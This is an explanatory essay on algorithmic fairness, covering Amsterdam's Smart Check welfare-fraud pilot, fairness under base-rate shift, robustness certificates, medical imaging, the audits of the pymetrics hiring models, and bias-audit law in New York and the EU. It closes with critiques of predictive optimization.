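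The team removed age and some other variables, and carried on. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the plans. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council was too emotional ever to agree. But its members mostly objected to profiling applicants at all, which no bias test could have addressed. Elected city councillors had little chance to address that objection either, because they first heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

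The city says that citizen participation played a crucial role. It did in the choice of variables, but the Participation Council's advice on whether to continue at all had no visible effect for twenty months.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

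The model's accuracy was also disappointing, according to Lighthouse Reports, which found that the number of investigations mostly rose while flagged applications were about as likely as before to need one. The City of Amsterdam reports more favorably that the model appeared to outperform the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Pulitzer Center reports that they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them. If it did, the city could compare the model only with how caseworkers had handled earlier applications, and the two assessments may be based on different comparisons.

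The excess of flags has a likely explanation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because the training data contained so many more true cases than ordinary practice. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of the training cases merited investigation, but only 7% of new applications do. If applications with errors look the same in both sets, and so do those without, Bayes' rule converts the threshold as follows:

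odds in practice = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

An applicant with a score of 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance, not a 56% chance, of needing investigation. The city could have dealt with this by raising the threshold.

The bias was harder to deal with. De Koning and others wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but he conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last edited in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the claim from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

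Stopping the pilot protected applicants from a model with an unexplained bias. But applications went back to caseworkers, who were wrongly flagging women and whose own bias nobody had corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not troubled by the comparison, since her group had always said that the existing process discriminated.

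### Possible causes of the reversal

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Reweighting is a plausible cause. The weights were based on the city's investigations, so they would have corrected too much if the differences between nationalities were smaller among ordinary applicants than among the people the city had chosen to investigate. But the same weights had looked about right on the applications from 2021 and 2022. The bias between men and women also reversed, although the weights did not target sex and could have affected that bias only indirectly, through features related to both sex and nationality.

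Staff judgements may have affected the measured bias, because a flag counted as wrong when an employee decided that the application did not need investigation. Both the pilot and the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. This may be a coincidence, but a change in how employees assessed flagged applications would alter the measured bias even if the model flagged the same people.

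Chance could also explain some of it, because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and, at a rate 22% higher, about 98 women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a difference at least this large would still occur in about 15% of such pilots. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men and the ratio stayed the same, that figure would fall to about 4%. The city also compared many groups, which makes it more likely that at least one comparison will look bad by chance.

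Fairness measurements on samples of this size can be very unstable. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, trained one model on each of several standard datasets and measured each model's fairness on repeated random samples of 1,000 people. On some datasets the results varied widely, although neither the model nor the population had changed. The good result before the pilot may therefore have been partly luck.

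The journalists' data cannot settle the matter. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign of manipulation and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions were similar. Because the totals covered one characteristic at a time, nobody could use them to check de Zwart's concern about women with a migration background.

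### How changing base rates upset equality

Selection rates, like precision, can change with the base rate while the model stays the same. If p is a group's base rate, its selection rate is

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose a score has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups, and 10% of each group commit fraud. The selection rate is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% in both. Now suppose that the share committing fraud doubles in group A, perhaps because of an economic shock that hits its members harder.

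| | Both groups before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 18% | 16% | 18% |
| Precision | 31% | 50% | 31% |

Before the change, all six rows were equal across the groups, but now only the two error rates are. Group A can now complain that the score selects more of its members, and group B can complain that more of its members are investigated needlessly. An innocent person in either group still has a 20% risk of being investigated.

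Amsterdam's chosen measure, the share of applicants wrongly flagged, depends on the base rate because it equals (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of applications that merit investigation and FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose the corrected model wrongly flagged 14% of applicants in each group in test data where 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications merited investigation. Its false positive rates were then about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch ones. If those rates stayed the same but only 7% of new applications in each group merited investigation, the model would wrongly flag about 25% of Dutch applicants and 33% of non-Dutch ones, a bias in the opposite direction to the one that occurred. With the Dutch base rate at 7%, more than about 30% of non-Dutch applications would have to merit investigation to reverse that bias. On these assumptions, the model's error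 rates must have changed too, or chance or staff judgements affected the count.

### The 2026 theorem

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) works out which kinds of equality survive when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. The paper assumes that within each group, the proportion of people with the condition can change, but the mix of features stays the same among people who have it and among people who don't. A hospital's data would meet this assumption if a disease became more common in one ethnic group but still looked the same on a scan.

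Under this assumption each group's true and false positive rates stay the same, because they depend only on what people with and without the condition look like. A model with equal error rates in the test data therefore keeps them. For selection rates, rearranging the formula gives

selection rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If the base rate changes by Δ, the selection rate changes by Δ × (TPR − FPR). Two groups that started with equal selection rates will still have them only if

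Δ in A × (TPR − FPR in A) = Δ in B × (TPR − FPR in B)

Suppose base rates change after deployment but each group's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) do not. Equal flag rates will stay equal if, in both groups, true cases are no more likely than anyone else to be flagged. Otherwise, the change in base rate multiplied by TPR − FPR must be the same in both groups, which would be a coincidence. In the example, TPR − FPR is 60 points in both groups, so the base rates would have to rise or fall by the same number of points. A 10-point rise in group A alone opens a 6-point gap in flag rates.

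Selection rates do not always stay equal when every group's base rate changes in the same proportion, contrary to a remark elsewhere in the paper. For example, a group with a base rate of 10%, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has a selection rate of 18%. So does a group where these figures are 20%, 70% and 5%. Doubling both base rates raises the first group's selection rate to 26% and the second's to 31%.

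Equal precision is also easily lost. Asiaee and Aryan show that it lasts only if the ratio of the true to the false positive rate is the same in both groups, or if the changes happen to satisfy a more complicated condition. In the table, the ratio is 4 in both groups, but precision still ends up unequal, at 50% and 31%.

 

An equal ratio is therefore not enough unless the base rates are equal as well.

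Asiaee and Aryan propose that designers who must keep selection rates equal, perhaps because the law requires it, adjust the thresholds after the change. The designers need the new base rates, which they can estimate before anyone knows the new outcomes, for example by solving the selection-rate formula for p. If the score now flags 32% of group A, the group's new base rate is (32 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 20%. The designers then correct the scores and choose a threshold for each group that makes the selection rates equal again.

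In a test on US census records, using separate thresholds for each group to equalise selection rates reduced the gap between those rates from 18.9 percentage points, in an unadjusted model, to 1.3. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. On artificial data, equalising selection rates increased the gap in error rates from about 3 percentage points to 15. The law may not allow separate thresholds.

These tests confirm the algebra but are weak evidence about real deployments, because the researchers created the changes themselves in a way that satisfied their assumption. Amsterdam's data probably did not satisfy it. The innocent people in the training data had all looked suspicious enough to be investigated, so they were unlikely to resemble innocent applicants in general. A hospital's data would violate the assumption if recorded cases of a disease rose because doctors had started to diagnose milder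 ones. Milder cases are harder to see on a scan, so the true positive rate could fall, and by more in one group than in another.

### Certificates for limited change

Ehyaei and colleagues offer a kind of guarantee that Thomas and colleagues left open, one that holds for every population within a set distance of the test data. They measure distance by how much people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other.

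In the simplest version, nobody's features move by more than a distance d. Only people within d of the decision threshold can then gain or lose a flag. To find the worst case, one imagines that everyone in group A who is just below the threshold moves above it, and everyone in group B who is just above it moves below:

worst gap = current gap + share of A just below + share of B just above

Suppose the false positive rate in the test data is 20% in group A and 18% in group B, a gap of 2 points. Among innocent people, 3% of group A are just below the threshold and 4% of group B are just above it. In the worst case, all of them cross it and the rates become 23% and 14%, a gap of 9 points. The designer repeats the calculation with the groups swapped and uses the larger gap. If that gap is 9 points, the model qualifies for a certificate with a limit of 10 points but not for one with a limit of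 5.

Another version limits the average distance that people move. In the worst case, the people who move are those whose moves widen the gap most for the distance they cover. In both versions, the designer needs enough test cases and has to allow for sampling error. Certificates are harder to get when one group is small, because a few people near the threshold make up a larger share of that group.

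Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of home-equity credit applications. They drew 1,000 cases, trained a model and compared its calculated worst-case gap with the gap in the full dataset, repeating this 10,000 times. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as it should be. The certificate can therefore protect against an unlucky sample, which would have been useful in Amsterdam, but the test does not show how well it works when a system moves to a new city or a new year.

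If the true change is larger than d, the certificate guarantees nothing. Suppose people in the example move by up to twice the distance, and 8% of group A and 9% of group B are now close enough to cross the threshold. The false positive rates could then be 28% for group A and 9% for group B, a gap of 19 points, though the actual gap might still be small.

Someone therefore has to choose d in advance, and they cannot learn from test data how much the world will change. Domain experts can help with parts of this; for example, a doctor may know how much blood results vary between laboratories. Checking afterwards whether the change stayed within d is difficult because the method compares people in the same group with the same label, so it requires labels for the new cases. With enough of those labels, the organisation could measure the error rates directly.

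The method also holds base rates fixed while allowing people's features to change a little. A certificate for equal selection rates would therefore not cover the change in the fraud table, however large d was, but one for equal error rates would still hold, because error rates do not depend on how common fraud is. The 2026 theorem covers a different risk, since it allows base rates to change as long as true cases and innocent people look the same as before.

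### Medical images from other hospitals

When a hospital adopts an imaging model from elsewhere, base rates and features usually both change. Its patients may be older or sicker, its scanners may produce different images, and its doctors may label borderline cases differently.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested whether models for detecting disease stay fair on data from new sources, using chest X-rays from six datasets as well as images of skin and eyes. They found that the models used signs of patients' demographic characteristics as shortcuts. Correcting for these shortcuts reduced the fairness gaps on new patients from the same source as the training data. But the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness on those patients often lost that advantage on data from elsewhere. The models that were fairest in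 new settings tended to encode the least demographic information.

One plausible reason is that the correction was fitted to local data. If a model overestimates disease in one group at the original hospital, developers can lower its scores for that group to correct this. At a hospital where the original error is smaller, the same reduction is too large. A model that relies less on signs of a patient's demographic group has less of this kind of error to correct, though it can still do badly for a group whose disease looks different or whose images are poorer.

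Developers could choose a better correction if they knew what had changed between hospitals. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Jessica Schrouff and colleagues tried to identify these changes for two medical applications. They found that real changes can be more complex than the single kind that many methods assume. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore needs to measure the model's errors on local patients, but a small hospital may have too few patients in each group to do so.

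## What audits, certificates and laws can establish

A hospital or employer that cannot test an algorithm itself has to rely on the vendor's assurances, an auditor's report, or the law to keep biased products off the market. The best-documented test of such assurances involved pymetrics, whose models screen job applicants for large employers. In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) told customers that it "proactively" debiases each algorithm to comply with US employment rules. University researchers who examined its code in 2020 found that the company ran the tests it promised. Other researchers later found, by examining its recommendations to employers, that some of its models clearly disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants.

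Applicants play at least twelve online games based on psychological experiments, which are supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, the employer picks at least 50 people who already do that job well, and they play the same games. The model learns to distinguish their play from that of other people in the company's database, and then recommends applicants who play like them. The employer's experts therefore influence the model mainly by choosing these people.

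Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who have stated their sex and race. It compares pass rates between the sexes and between racial groups:

impact ratio = pass rate of the least selected group ÷ pass rate of the most selected group

The ratio must be at least 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which US regulators set out in 1978 to detect adverse impact. The company looks for a set of game features that predicts well and passes this test. If it finds none, it doesn't release a model.

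### The 2020 audit

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the first audit. pymetrics funded it through a grant to Northeastern University, which received all the money before delivering its findings and kept the right to publish them. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the university team states that these four did not alter the methods or results.

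The auditors received pymetrics' code and the working files for seven completed models. The company had picked five at random from recent projects, and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with its data.

Pymetrics' code calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use race or sex as an input. The auditors then acted as a dishonest employer and fed the system distorted data about the employees it was meant to imitate. Each time, the system either failed to find an acceptable model or produced one that passed the test. Nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. The company guarded against this with a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a colleague, which the auditors considered reasonable.

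The auditors also checked whether how pymetrics handled skipped games could have distorted the test. Pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players, but groups differed in how much they skipped and in how they played. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the model they had data for still passed.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, a report to the company by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concludes that pymetrics passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. They did not ask whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, or check the tests that pymetrics says it runs every year on models in use. The company had been interested in examining such groups, but regulators did not require this, and choosing a less accurate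 model to meet an optional standard might have exposed it to legal challenge.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents this audit as an example of accountability done well. The audit was open, since the auditors published their contract, budget and work plan. It established that pymetrics ran the test it described and that the test worked on people in the company's database, but the auditors could not directly check whether those people resembled the applicants for a particular job. They considered the company's yearly tests a reasonable safeguard against a mismatch, but had not audited those tests.

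### The models in use

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed what the models did in practice. The company pymetrics gave them its records from December 2018 to December 2022 and could not veto their findings. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models turned down about 42% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to look at those.

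Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for every position where enough applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

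To allow for chance differences among hundreds of positions, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence for each position so that, on average, at most 5% of the differences counted as real are due to chance. Without the correction, 136 of the 772 positions analysed for Black applicants (17.6%) showed adverse impact on them. With it, about 82 positions (10.6%) did. The corrected figures were 5.3% for Asian applicants, 0.8% for Hispanic applicants and 0.5% for white applicants.

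The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.9% of all Black applicants' applications, or almost 40,000. This share may be so much higher than 10.6% partly because a difference is easier to detect in a position with many applicants. The headline of Lichtenberg's (2026) *Fortune* report, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, describes over 25% of Black applicants as "tainted by bias". But most of the almost 40,000 applications would have had the same result without the disparity. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of the applications (about 29%) would have succeeded.

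Some of the models failed in use, although they had presumably passed the company's test before release. The researchers could not see how pymetrics had developed each model, and the cause is not established. One plausible explanation is that the bias group differed from the real applicants. People who apply to be a financial analyst in London are not a random sample of everyone who has played the games, and differences between groups in how they play may be larger among these applicants.

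Only 40.2% of applicants stated their race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the problem, because they had to leave out positions where too few applicants answered and could not count affected applicants who didn't answer. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race play the games differently from those who don't.

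### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two employers, with these results.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Bank job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.93 |

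The bank's model clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but a vendor that publishes only the bottom row passes. Each fair position the vendor adds to the pool makes the disparity in the bank's model harder to notice. Something similar seems to have happened at pymetrics. The 11,513 additional recommendations would have raised the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, so the disparity in roughly a tenth of the positions was large enough to account for the whole pooled gap.

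Pooling can also let opposite disparities cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but equal numbers of men and women overall.

Pooling results across jobs can even reverse the comparison. Suppose 300 Black and 100 white people apply for a job with many openings, and a model recommends 60% of the Black applicants and 80% of the white ones. For a job with few openings, 100 Black and 300 white people apply, and a second model recommends 10% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white ones. Both models fail the four-fifths rule. But the pooled rates are 47.5% for Black applicants and 35% for white ones, because most of the Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get.

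Grouping similar jobs together can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. The pooled ratio for Black applicants to computer and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the limit, yet 8 of the 48 positions in that group showed adverse impact.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) found a similar pattern at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists. In about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's chance of reaching a shortlist was 0.79 times men's. Non-binary candidates were less than a third as likely as men to reach one, though there were only 285 of them. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the records, so comparing selection rates could not have revealed their exclusion.

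A quarter of the audit's records did not give the candidate's gender, and none described qualifications or experience. Dividing the data by salary, age and sector creates many small groups, and some will have low ratios by chance. An auditor therefore has to choose a level of detail before looking at the results. For hiring, the individual position is a sensible choice, because people compete for a particular job and the law judges the employer at that level.

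### What an audit can miss

The 2020 auditors assumed that pymetrics had given them representative material. They had no reason to doubt it and watched a live demonstration to confirm it, but some companies will be less cooperative. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, found that a company that chooses its own sample can pass a fairness test that its full data would fail. An auditor who can draw cases from the complete records is much harder to mislead.

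An honest sample does not help if the auditor has accepted a poor objective, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of their need for it. A model that recommends people at random will also pass the four-fifths rule, given enough applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that an automated CV screening tool may look neutral because it cannot tell candidates apart. The paper also describes a reanalysis of data on age discrimination in hiring, in which models that seemed unbiased had a 10-point disparity once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

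An audit of one employer's model also cannot show whether the same people are being rejected everywhere they apply. pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so two employers' seemingly separate decisions may rely on the same results. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, and each had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues did a more careful calculation using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more people rejected for every position than independent decisions would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies.

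To find out whether these people were simply weak candidates, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people they got results for was recommended by at least 52 models. But someone would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Discrimination law offers little help, since the people rejected everywhere need not share a race, sex or age.

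### What the law requires

Under US employment law, adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer, but it is not illegal in itself. The employer can defend a test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but may still lose if another method would serve as well with less adverse impact. Defending the games therefore depends on whether they predict job performance, which the 2020 audit did not examine. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on this either, and could not say whether a less discriminatory model was available. They add that a 2025 executive order called this area of law into question, and that its future is unclear.

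The Federal Trade Commission's order against IntelliVision, the face recognition company, covers only the company's advertising claims. It does not require the product to be free of bias, and a company that makes no such claim has nothing to substantiate. This gives vendors a reason to be specific. The pymetrics white paper specifies the employment rules its claim refers to, so an outsider can check the claim against them. Because those rules apply to each job, the pooled figures only weakly support the claim, and the results for single positions count against it.

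New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. It sets no minimum impact ratio for the tool. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to call for merging a vendor's data from several employers, which can hide a disparity like the one in the bank example.

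Compliance has also been poor. Galdón-Clavell cites a study in which only 5% of employers had posted an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. That 96% is little evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers have some discretion over whether the law covers them, and those with bad results have the most reason to decide it does not. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) adds that the law places no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

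The European Union's AI Act goes furthest towards requiring companies to reduce bias. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and Article 10 requires their developers to use data that are sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Under strict conditions, the Act lets them process sensitive information such as ethnicity for this purpose, which could help with gaps like those in the pymetrics records. Employers' duties include assigning people to oversee the system, monitoring it and telling applicants that AI is being used.

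These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Galdón-Clavell, a simplification package agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act sets no numerical limit on bias. European standards bodies are drafting a standard for managing bias, prEN 18283, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Most developers of hiring systems will assess their own compliance, so a certificate of conformity would mean that the company believes it followed the required process, but would not show that its product treats applicants fairly.

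All these rules are hard to apply when several companies supply parts of one system. In an example from Sharma and Molamohammadi, a program that extracts information from CVs may show no bias by itself but still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with another company's ranking model and sets a cut-off. The employer is usually liable but cannot inspect the parts, while the vendors cannot see how their products work together. In Barcelona, neither the agency nor the auditors could find out how the platform matched candidates to jobs. Vendors may update their models at any time, so a yearly audit can be out of date within weeks.

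### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

Better audits would not satisfy critics who think algorithms are the wrong place to look for fairness. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness is a property of institutions. What happens to a defendant or an applicant depends on the whole procedure, including the people who act on a score and the chance to appeal, and may depend little on the algorithm's statistics.

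Research on Kentucky found that white defendants benefited more than Black ones when courts introduced a risk score for people awaiting trial. The score was no more racially biased than the judges. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. An audit of the score would have missed this difference between counties.

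Narayanan also thinks that attention to group differences distracts from other objections. If COMPAS had made equal errors about Black and white defendants, it would still have helped courts jail people for crimes they had not committed. He describes a survey in which researchers asked people to choose between time in jail and being the victim of various crimes. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. The researchers concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

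Narayanan's main complaint about hiring tools is that vendors gain good publicity from bias audits while nobody checks whether their products work. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that it gave the same candidate a much higher score when glasses or a bookshelf were digitally added. Narayanan argues that such tools demean applicants even if they treat every group equally badly. He also says that employers use them mostly for low-paid work such as retail and call centres, so the harm falls on poorer people. This last point does not fit pymetrics very well, since most of the positions in its records were white-collar jobs.

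Narayanan, Angelina Wang and others make a broader case against predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and making decisions about them on that basis. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they examine eight such systems, from criminal justice to hiring, and argue that all of them share the same faults: the target is rarely what people care about, the training data seldom match the setting, and nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

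One objection from Wang and colleagues is that a predictive model needs its goal fixed in advance, while officials normally work out what they value by comparing actual policies. In allocating livers for transplant, someone may not know how many extra years of life for one patient would justify leaving another in danger until they see who would get a liver under each rule. When the goal has to come first, whoever is most persistent often chooses it, or developers pick one that is easy to model. Wang and colleagues would like to combine predictions with simpler rules based on categories. They think the United States did well to distribute scarce COVID-19 vaccines by broad priority groups, because this made room for several values.

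"Category error" is too strong for the pymetrics case. If a model turns down 42% of applications and recruiters rarely look at the rejected ones, its selections are close to being the institution's decisions. The phrase suits Kentucky better, where judges could do as they liked with the score, but even there researchers discovered the problem by comparing outcomes between groups. Narayanan accepts such fairness measures as diagnostic tools that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, but objects to treating them as targets that make a system fair once it meets them.

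### The bias of the alternative

The usual reply to these critics is that somebody still has to decide whom to interview or detain, and people are biased too. In the earlier experiment with invented applications, which Bommasani and colleagues mention, 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. Comparing this with their own 10.6% doesn't show that ordinary hiring is fairer, because the invented applicants were equally qualified by design, while the real applicants at pymetrics may differ in ways that matter for the job.

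For bail, Narayanan quotes the simulation of New York courts that also produced the 42% reduction in jailing. If the courts had instead kept the jail population constant, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7%. In either case, they could also have reduced racial disparities. He does not dispute this comparison but says it does not settle how many people should be in jail at all.

The reply shows that finding bias in an algorithm is not enough to justify abandoning it. But it doesn't justify adopting one unless somebody has measured the existing procedure by the same standard, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers. An agency can also consider options besides a model or an official's discretion, such as publishing simple rules or spending the money for a model on helping more people. Narayanan cites work showing that, under some conditions, helping more people does more good than identifying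 the neediest more accurately.

Concentration also matters because a fault in one vendor's method can affect applicants to 156 companies, while a prejudiced manager affects applicants to only one. But researchers could measure the fault at pymetrics because one company held all the records and agreed to share them. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access, as the EU already does for the largest online platforms.
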